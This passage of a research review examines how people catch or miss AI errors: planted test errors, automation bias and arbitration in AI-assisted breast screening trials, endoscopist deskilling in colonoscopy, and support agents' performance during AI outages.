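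Because real threats are rare, airport software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was a test. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback, and the software records how many they find. In the laboratory, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets afterwards. It is harder to show that planted threats help airport screeners find real ones, because real bombs are too rare to measure the difference.

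Yin and colleagues propose the same method for AI outputs. The employer plants known errors and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. In the earlier example, if 5% of outputs contain a planted error, the bonus has to exceed 100, because 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. The required bonus does not depend on how often the AI makes mistakes. A worker who cannot tell planted errors from real ones has to check everything to earn the bonus, so the real errors get checked too. In simulations of data labelling, the method achieved the same statistical precision for 70% to 80% less money, but the simulated workers behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

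The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or people will learn to find only the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has actually made, since these are the hardest to tell apart from its new ones. The employer also needs a reliable way to remove any planted error that the checker misses, so that an invoice office, for example, doesn't pay a fake bill.

Planted errors can also increase false overrides, which the model by Yin and colleagues leaves out. Suppose the AI makes two real errors in 1,000 outputs, and the planted ones make a clerk more suspicious. If the false override rate rises by one percentage point, the clerk rejects about ten more good outputs to catch at most two more real errors. That is worthwhile if the errors are high-value forged bills, but not if they are small mistakes. Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures also applies, though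 revealing each planted error afterwards, as airports do, should reduce the harm.

Yin and colleagues note that companies that pay people to label data already use test items with known answers to screen workers and set bonuses. For other office work with AI, people seem to recommend planting errors more often than they do it. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney advises banks to occasionally insert errors into AI outputs and share the detection results anonymously with the team, but the article names no bank that does this. It also reports that in a survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% chose reviewers' deference to AI as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, the most common answer.

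Planting errors to test recruiters is difficult because most employers have no equivalent of Dell'Acqua's mathematics scores. A company knows how well the people it hired performed, so it could give a successful employee's old application a low AI score, disguise the name, and see whether a recruiter overrules the score. But it doesn't know how well the applicants it rejected would have performed, and they may include good candidates that both its software and its recruiters missed.

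## Breast screening with AI as adviser, second reader or sorter

Breast screening programmes, unlike employers that reject applicants, learn about many of their mistakes, because most of the cancers they miss later cause symptoms or show up at another screening. Researchers can then compare what the AI flagged on the old images with what people decided, and estimate how often people caught the AI's errors and how often they wrongly overrode it in real cases.

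### Double reading and arbitration

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two trained readers, mostly radiologists and specialist radiographers, examine each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, other readers, called arbitrators, make the final decision. At some centres, arbitrators also review every case that both readers want to recall (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*).

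Double reading still misses cancers. In Germany, which also uses two readers, screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Double reading also takes up a lot of experts' time, and Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Forecasters expect the shortfall to reach 40% by 2028.

Researchers judge screening mainly by its sensitivity (the share of women with cancer who are recalled) and its specificity (the share of women without cancer who are not recalled). They also count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening is due.

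A programme can add AI to this process in four ways:

- The AI marks suspicious areas on the image while a person reads it.
- The AI takes the place of the second reader, and people arbitrate when it disagrees with the first.
- The AI scores each woman's images for risk, and the score determines whether one or two people read them.
- Two people read the images as usual, and the AI then flags cases they decided not to recall.

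In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screenings. Overall, programmes with AI found as many cancers as those without it. Using AI to sort screenings by risk reduced recalls by 11% and greatly reduced the amount of reading. Replacing the second reader with AI had no clear effect on recalls, and the researchers warn that it may just move work to arbitration. But most of the 13 studies were simulations that combined an AI's output with decisions people had made years earlier, so they could not show how readers behave after seeing the AI's findings.

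### Readers who see wrong advice

A radiologist who sees the AI's assessment before deciding is in the same position as Dell'Acqua's recruiters. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that assessment is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast looks. With each mammogram, they showed a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

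| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column, in effect a catch rate, shows that even the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong suggestions. All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth or more of its correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying it. The inexperienced radiologists changed a correct suggestion to a wrong rating about as often as they changed a wrong one to a correct rating, so their disagreements with the AI did not indicate whether it had made a mistake.

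These figures do not predict what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also never rated the images without suggestions, so they might have made some of the errors anyway. And a rating one category off is less serious than a missed cancer.

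Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, filled two of these gaps by using a commercial AI and having people read the same images without it. Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with the AI's marks. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

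These are omission errors, like those of Skitka's students, who missed far more events when their flight aid failed to announce them. The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, where the AI's marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading unaided, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks.

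The study was small, and every reader saw the images without AI first, so fatigue or familiarity could have affected the second round. The paper recommends that AI companies set their systems to miss fewer cancers without adding marks, because readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none. A given AI can be set to miss fewer cancers only by marking more areas, so achieving both aims would require a more accurate AI.

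AI marks can still help radiologists overall. *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists read images from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions. Similarly, the flight aid improved people's overall scores but worsened their performance on the events it got wrong.

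Experience protects people to some extent, but studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. The very experienced readers did not change their ratings. This result is more encouraging than Dratsch's, but it comes from a handful of readers and 20 scans.

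In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching people how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable. Agarwal's fact-checking experiment supports showing probabilities. The evidence for accountability is weaker, because making pilots in a flight simulator accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

None of these measures changes the order in which the reader sees the image and the advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. If so, the problem is seeing someone else's answer first, which can also affect a human second reader who sees the first reader's marks.

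### Sorting women by risk in the MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial is the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening with completed follow-up among the studies discussed here. It assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to a workflow in which AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Sossavi and colleagues set out the rule:

| AI score | Who read the images |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist, without the AI's marks |
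| 8 or 9 | One radiologist, with the AI's marks |
| 10 | Two radiologists, with the AI's marks |

Radiologists also recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. The design therefore combined sorting with advice, and a person looked at every examination.

About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That works out at an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

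*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 82 cancers against 93. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI workflow if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They narrowly did, as the plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The evidence therefore shows that the AI workflow was not much worse and may have been better, which is a weaker claim than Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases".

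Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sánchez gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. In this trial,

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening found about 80% of the cancers with AI (6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55)) and about 74% without it (5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76)); the rest were interval cancers. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have needed treatment.

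MASAI is still good evidence that this workflow is safe enough to use and saves a lot of reading. Programmes in Denmark and Germany have also reported finding more cancers after they introduced AI.

### Why the overall results hide the catch rate

MASAI compared two complete workflows. Its sensitivity figure combines cancers that the AI scored as high risk with those that a radiologist found despite a low-risk score. Only the second group counts towards the catch rate for cancers the AI missed. The table shows two imaginary programmes, each screening women with 1,000 cancers among them. For simplicity, readers in both programmes accept every correct AI flag.

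| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flags | 700 | 780 |
| Cancers the AI misses | 300 | 220 |
| AI misses that readers find | 100 | 20 |
| Total cancers found | 800 | 800 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Catch rate for missed cancers | 33% | 9% |

Both programmes would report the same sensitivity. Programme B has the better AI, but its readers have almost stopped finding the cancers the AI misses. If a new X-ray machine made both AI systems worse, Programme B's readers would catch a much smaller share of the missed cancers than Programme A's.

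Calculating the real catch rate requires the AI's score and the reader's decision for every cancer, including those diagnosed later. The 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group could include some that neither the AI nor the radiologist noticed, and others that the AI marked but the radiologist dismissed. A better AI could help with the first kind, and better use of its marks could help with the second.

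Sorting also changes what readers expect to find. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unknowingly shift their threshold when a reading list has an unusually high share of cancers. Low-risk examinations could cause the opposite problem, because cancers are rarer there than in ordinary screening, and the volunteers who searched for tools in luggage images missed more tools when tools were rare. A low-risk examination also has only one reader, so nobody else can catch the AI's mistake.

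In other sorting designs, no human reads the examinations that the AI clears, so nobody can catch the cancers it misses among them. The AI cleared between 20% and 70% of examinations this way in some of the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed. If the AI is good, few cancers may be lost. In one Swedish simulation, in which AI cleared the lowest-risk cases, cancer detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000, while recalls fell from 3.6% to 2.8%.

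### What arbitrators did with the AI's flags

When AI replaces the second reader, people still have to settle its disagreements with the first reader. Warren and colleagues studied this using old mammograms from two London centres, for which they knew the original decisions and the women's later diagnoses. They analysed 45,602 of the initial 50,000 women, excluding the rest mainly because the AI could not process some types of examination.

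The researchers kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with one from a Google AI system. They then recruited 22 NHS readers, who worked in pairs to arbitrate the cases that the centres' own rules would have sent to arbitration. The pairs also arbitrated cases from the original two human readers for comparison, judging 8,732 cases altogether. They looked at the current images and any earlier ones before seeing the AI's marks and the first reader's notes.

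A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the mammogram. In the table's "before arbitration" figures, a woman counts as recalled if either reader flagged her.

| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for 352 cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
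| Sensitivity for 136 interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity for 235 cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity for all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The sensitivity for all cancers looks low because just over half of them were found only later. The 100% is true by definition, since the original readers had found those cancers.

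With AI as the second reader, screening performed about as well after arbitration as it did with two human readers. Before arbitration, the AI workflow had flagged about a third of the cancers that would appear later, more than twice the share flagged by two people. Arbitration removed most of this advantage, so the AI workflow did not lead to earlier detection.

Using AI halved the number of readings but saved less than half the work, because arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, they more than doubled. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would fall by about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

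### False recalls removed and cancers lost

A false override in breast screening can leave a cancer untreated, whereas in an invoice office it may delay an honest supplier's payment by a day. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct flags from the AI. Of these, 13 were on women whose cancer the original screening had found, 28 on women with interval cancers and 52 on women whose cancer appeared at the next screening.

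The AI flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators overruled 2,307 (74%) of those flags. They avoided about 25 false recalls for each of the 93 correct cancer flags they overruled.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how a programme weighs the anxiety and tests that follow a false recall against a delay of up to three years in finding a cancer. It also depends on which flags count as lost. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases for which the researchers knew the cancer's position, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so arbitrators were right to dismiss the mark even though the woman had cancer. In the other 48, the AI had located at least one cancer. If only those 48 count as lost flags, about 48 false recalls were avoided for each one.

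The arbitrators seem to have had little ability to tell the AI's early warnings from its false alarms. In the study, the AI flagged about 28% of the 371 interval and next-screening cancers, or roughly 105. The arbitrators overruled 80 of these flags (about 76%), almost the same share as among women without cancer (74%). They were much better at recognising cancers that the original screening had found, overruling only 13 of about 332 flags, but those cancers were easier to see and the first reader had often flagged them too.

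The arbitrators may have had good reasons for many of the dismissals. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the women arbitrated in the AI workflow. The AI did not analyse earlier images, so a reader who saw that an area had not changed had evidence that the AI lacked, though the AI was sometimes still right. In 20 of the overruled cases, the AI had marked wrong places as well as correct ones, which may also have led arbitrators to doubt the correct marks.

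Arbitration also seems to have dismissed most of the cancers that the first reader caught and the AI missed. Based on the published percentages, the AI passed as normal about 20 of the 352 cancers found at the original screening. The first reader flagged about 17 of these, but only about 6 were still flagged after arbitration. These numbers are small and approximate, and the cancers may have been unusually faint. Even so, overall sensitivity was nearly identical to that of two human readers, which would make it hard to guess that only around 30% of the cancers missed by the AI were caught.

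An earlier Swedish trial suggests that panels are more reluctant to act on flags from an AI than on those from a colleague. In ScreenTrustCAD, which covered about 55,000 women, a panel discussed every case that a radiologist or the AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports these results:

| Who flagged the case | Share the panel recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
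|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

If the panel had applied the same standard to both sources, these shares of recalled women who had cancer should have been closer. The panel appears to have required stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags, which would mean more false overrides. The researchers acknowledge that the AI may instead have been picking up signs that are harder for people to see.

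Panels could learn from the outcomes of their decisions, but those outcomes take years to arrive. Warren and colleagues suggest giving readers feedback on the AI's predictions and the actual diagnoses, showing how confident the AI is in each mark, and letting the AI use earlier images. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial of AI as the second reader, with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, which should provide more evidence. The trial would be most useful for studying whether people catch AI errors if it recorded the AI's result, the first reader's decision and the arbitrators' decision separately.

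### Keeping the AI's result hidden in Aberdeen

In the GEMINI study, readers at an Aberdeen screening service decided whether to recall each woman before anyone saw the AI's findings. The study covered 10,889 women in 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two people read each woman's images, and if they disagreed, a third made the decision. If the decision was not to recall her but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers looked at the images again, this time with the AI's marks.

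The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had decided not to recall, about 12% of the total. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check raised detection by 10%. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration and had not been recalled.

The first readers in this design never see whether the AI has marked a mammogram, so they cannot be misled when it misses a cancer. The AI's false alarms reach only the senior readers, who dismissed most of them quickly and spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of all flagged cases. They found three of the 11 cancers in these short reviews, so quick reviews were not always careless.

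However, nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 dismissals were false overrides. The senior readers' most common reason, given for 54% of the dismissals, was that they saw no noticeable change since an earlier mammogram. Arbitrators in London also relied on earlier images, and some of the women they cleared had cancer. The three-year follow-up that would show how often this happened in Aberdeen was not available when the study appeared.

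The extra check increased the service's work. To see whether AI could save work elsewhere, de Vries and colleagues assessed 17 workflows they had specified in advance. Only the extra check ran in the clinic, and the other 16 were wholly or partly simulated from the recorded decisions. Their main workflow combined the real extra check with a simulated change, in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need recalling.

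| Workflow | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after human reading (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader when both it and the first reader would not recall (simulated) | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both combined (partly simulated) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The workload figures are based on one person reviewing each of the AI's flags. With two reviewers, the combined saving falls to 25%, and with three it falls to 19%. The study used two or three reviewers, so its extra check in live use probably increased the number of readings by about 12% to 18%, rather than the 6% calculated for one reviewer.

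The simulation also assumes that the first reader would make the same decisions even if no second person were going to read the mammogram. Readers might become more careful, or they might rely on the AI to find what they missed, as people may have done when they inspected circuit boards after a robot. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test such changes. The 31% saving is a forecast, unlike the 10% gain in detection, which comes from real decisions.

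### The price of independent judgement

GEMINI's live design protects human judgement most, because two readers and any arbitrator reach their decision without the AI. ScreenTrustCAD offers some further support for this design. Its radiologists also read without seeing the AI's results, and adding the AI's flags to those of two radiologists raised detection from 4.50 to 4.84 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 2.93% to 3.1%. A programme using this design must pay for two full readings and then for reviewing the AI's flags, most of which are false alarms.

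The other designs save work by giving up some of that independence:

| Design | Who judges without seeing the AI's result | Effect on human work |
|---|---|---|
| Marks shown during reading | Nobody | Saves no readings, and many marks slow readers down |
| AI as second reader | The first reader, if the screen hides the AI's result | About 40% less reading time, but 53% more arbitrations |
| AI sorts cases, as in MASAI | Nobody fully, though readers of low-scoring cases see no marks | 44% fewer readings |
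| AI as extra reader | Two readers and any arbitrator | 6% more readings for each person who reviews a flag |

AI as the second reader is a reasonable compromise for a service that is short of staff. It keeps one independent human judgement on every woman whose images the AI can process, and it lets the service see where people and the AI disagree. But hiding the AI's result from the first reader protects only that reader's judgement. Arbitrators still have to decide what to do with the AI's flags, and in London they dismissed most of its early warnings.

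Even when staff time is plentiful, readers who cannot see the AI's marks lose any help the marks would have given. A service could have the first reader record an unaided decision, then reveal the marks and allow a change. A second look would be needed only where the reader and the AI disagreed. The reader might still defer to the AI then, but the service could count how often a correct decision became a wrong one.

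Independent reading also gives people regular practice at reading without the AI, which they still have to do for some women's images. The London system could not process 8.7% of examinations, the Aberdeen system excluded about 10%, and a software fault in Aberdeen kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI. People had to read all of these unaided, which would be harder for readers who had lost the skill.

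## Colonoscopy and customer support when the AI is switched off

Screening readers need to be able to read images unaided even while the AI is running, because the AI doesn't mark the cancers it misses. Unaided skill is hard to measure in people who use AI every day. Researchers were able to measure it in Polish colonoscopy clinics, where the AI was on some days and off on others, and at a software company whose AI sometimes broke down. Both used augmentation-style designs, in which a person does the job and the AI advises. But the doctors seemed to get worse at working unaided, while the company's support staff seemed to get better.

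### Colonoscopies before and after the AI arrived

During a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single examination, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some of the missed adenomas never appear on the screen, and others appear but the doctor doesn't recognise them. The AI in the Polish clinics draws a green box around anything on the screen that resembles a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera, judges each box and must find any polyps the software doesn't mark.

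*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics that introduced this system at the end of 2021. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations with the new system in place. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

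The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days with AI, the same clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is better than on days without it but no better than before they introduced it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may also distort trials in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI. The doctors' unaided work may be worse than it used to be, which would make the AI look more useful than it is.

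The missed adenomas may not have been the most dangerous. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before the AI was introduced and in eight afterward.

### Lost skill or a busier clinic

The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the AI arrived, compared with 795 in the three months before. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics free to see more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that busier and more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would help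 to settle this. All four clinics adopted the AI, so the study also had no comparison clinic without it.

The patients changed too. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

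The result also depends heavily on a few people. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Unusually high results tend to drop back towards the average anyway, and the researchers accept that this could explain part of the fall.

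Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period so that the doctors' skills would have little time to change for other reasons. They argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. But if so, AI is also less likely to have worn down their skills that quickly. Osmani suggested that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to waiting for a green box might look around the screen less, even when no box will appear. Eye-tracking research found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less when they used AI, which offers some support for this explanation.

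Several critics wrote to the journal, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The Polish researchers replied that their study was a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Results from Norway, Japan and a training programme

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill at detecting polyps. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps more often with AI, but the gain did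 not clearly last after the AI was removed. The six experienced doctors found them about equally often in all three phases.

The table shows how often doctors working without AI found polyps (Norway) or adenomas (Poland). Because these measures differ, only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Doctors | Without earlier AI use | With earlier AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
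| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | 30.3% | 35.5% |

The rise among the less experienced Norwegians disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, so the trial does not rule out a loss like the one in Poland. AI also did not raise these doctors' rates while it was on. They may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

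Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

A Japanese study complicates this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, covered three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it, as in Poland. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But over three years, doctors could have improved through ordinary experience, which could hide some harm from the AI. The patGroups may also have differed. In *Reply to Henry and East*,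 a response to critics, Okumura reports that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it, and attributes the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the groups.

Orzeszko and colleagues studied six beginners, three who had trained with the AI system used in the Polish clinics and three who had trained without it. They compared the first 1,000 unaided examinations that each doctor did after training. The doctors who had trained with AI found more adenomas and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. The researchers think that frequent alerts during training taught them to look more carefully. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

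Together, these studies suggest that a large, permanent loss of skill is unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller or temporary one. In the October 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that still needs testing.

### Support agents during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) studied 5,172 human customer-support agents who answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines. The AI read each chat, suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past chats and labeled those from the company's top performers. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

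With the AI, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents and close to zero for the best.

The system occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. The AI normally offers no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, but during that outage the share rose to almost 100%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the larger outages to see how quickly agents finished chats without the AI.

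While the AI was working, chats became 10% to 15% shorter as soon as agents got access and stayed that way. During outages, agents who had used the AI for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but after three months they were faster. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary of the research, adds that they outperformed agents who had never used the system.

The researchers interpret this as learning. Agents' extra speed during outages grew with months of AI use, and it appeared among those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start but not among those who had often ignored them. If agents had only been copying suggestions, the extra speed should have vanished in every outage. If the AI had eroded their skills, they should have been slower than before they used it. An agent who sees a customer respond well to a suggested question can use it again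 without the AI.

Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems on those days. Agents who followed the AI's suggestions may also have been more eager to learn in the first place.

More importantly for error catching, the researchers knew how long each chat lasted during an outage but not whether the agent had solved the problem, and a fast chat can end with a wrong answer. They also didn't record which of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Agents followed only about 38% of the suggestions, so they were not approving everything, but we don't know whether the ones they rejected were the wrong ones.

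The best agents followed more suggestions over time, even though the AI slightly lowered the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that these agents found it easier to accept an adequate reply than to write a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, similarly found that an AI assistant raised customers' ratings most for the weakest agents and lowered them for the strongest. That study does not establish whether agents learn or lose skills in the long run.

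### Why the results differ

The two kinds of AI give people different things to learn from. A suggested reply is a worked example of what an expert would ask or explain, and the agent soon sees how the customer reacts. A green box shows where a polyp is but not how to search for one. A beginner may learn from it what a flat, pale growth looks like, which would fit the results from the training programme. A doctor with 28 years' experience already knows that, so they have little to learn from the box, and relying on it may weaken their habit of searching the whole screen.

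Experience matters for the same reason. The support agents who gained most were new or struggling, and had the most to learn from their colleagues' best replies. The Polish doctors were already well practised, so the AI could add almost nothing to their skill, but relying on it could weaken that skill. Beginners do not always learn from AI, though. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while the AI was on, but the trial could not show that they kept any of the improvement.

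The studies also judged performance differently, using how quickly support agents finished and how much doctors found. A doctor who has become less thorough might also finish sooner, and would then look more skilled if judged by speed. A fairer comparison would need data on how many customers came back with the same problem after an outage.

Neither study measured how often people caught AI errors. Finding adenomas unaided is at least close to what a doctor must do when the AI misses one. Answering customers quickly is less like spotting a bad suggestion, so the outage results, though they come from many more people, are weaker evidence about error catching than the Polish results.

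### Practising without the AI

As a remedy, critics of the Polish study most often propose regular work with the AI off, much as Bainbridge advised for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling it during routine work or on a simulator. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest it for trainees. Neither letter reports a test of the idea.

The Polish clinics nearly tested regular practice without AI by accident. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than any practice schedule would require. If AI caused the fall in detection, working without it on alternate days was not enough to prevent that fall. The Japanese doctors divided their work similarly and did not get worse, so the evidence on this arrangement is mixed. In the flight simulator experiments, handing people the task back for ten minutes improved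 their monitoring, but only over a single session.

Practice without AI may work better with feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually never finds out. A clinic could leave the software running out of sight, record what it would have marked and go through the misses with the doctor afterwards. This would help the patient whose adenoma the doctor missed only if the doctor saw the marks before the examination ended. Days without AI are also worse for patients. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 on those days than on days with it.

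People could also try the task before they see the AI's answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from an AI's solutions to mathematics problems if they tried the problems first. A support agent could draft a reply to one chat in ten before the AI's suggestion appears, though those chats would take longer.

Employers could also give AI mainly to the people it helps. Pedersen and colleagues recommend prioritising trainees and early-career doctors, and the support company's best agents gained little from its system. The AI also learns from those agents' chats, so if they start sending its suggestions instead of writing their own replies, later versions will have fewer good new answers to learn from.

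Van de Sande and colleagues object to calling every such change deskilling. They argue that people who hand part of a task to a reliable tool can put their attention elsewhere, as a doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the folds of the bowel. They say this does harm only if an organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong, so they want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. The distinction is reasonable, but scanning the image is the skill a doctor needs to catch a polyp the AI has missed. A company can start measuring performance without AI during its outages, if it records whether the answers were right as well as how fast they came.

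## Consultants, product developers and advertising teams with AI assistants

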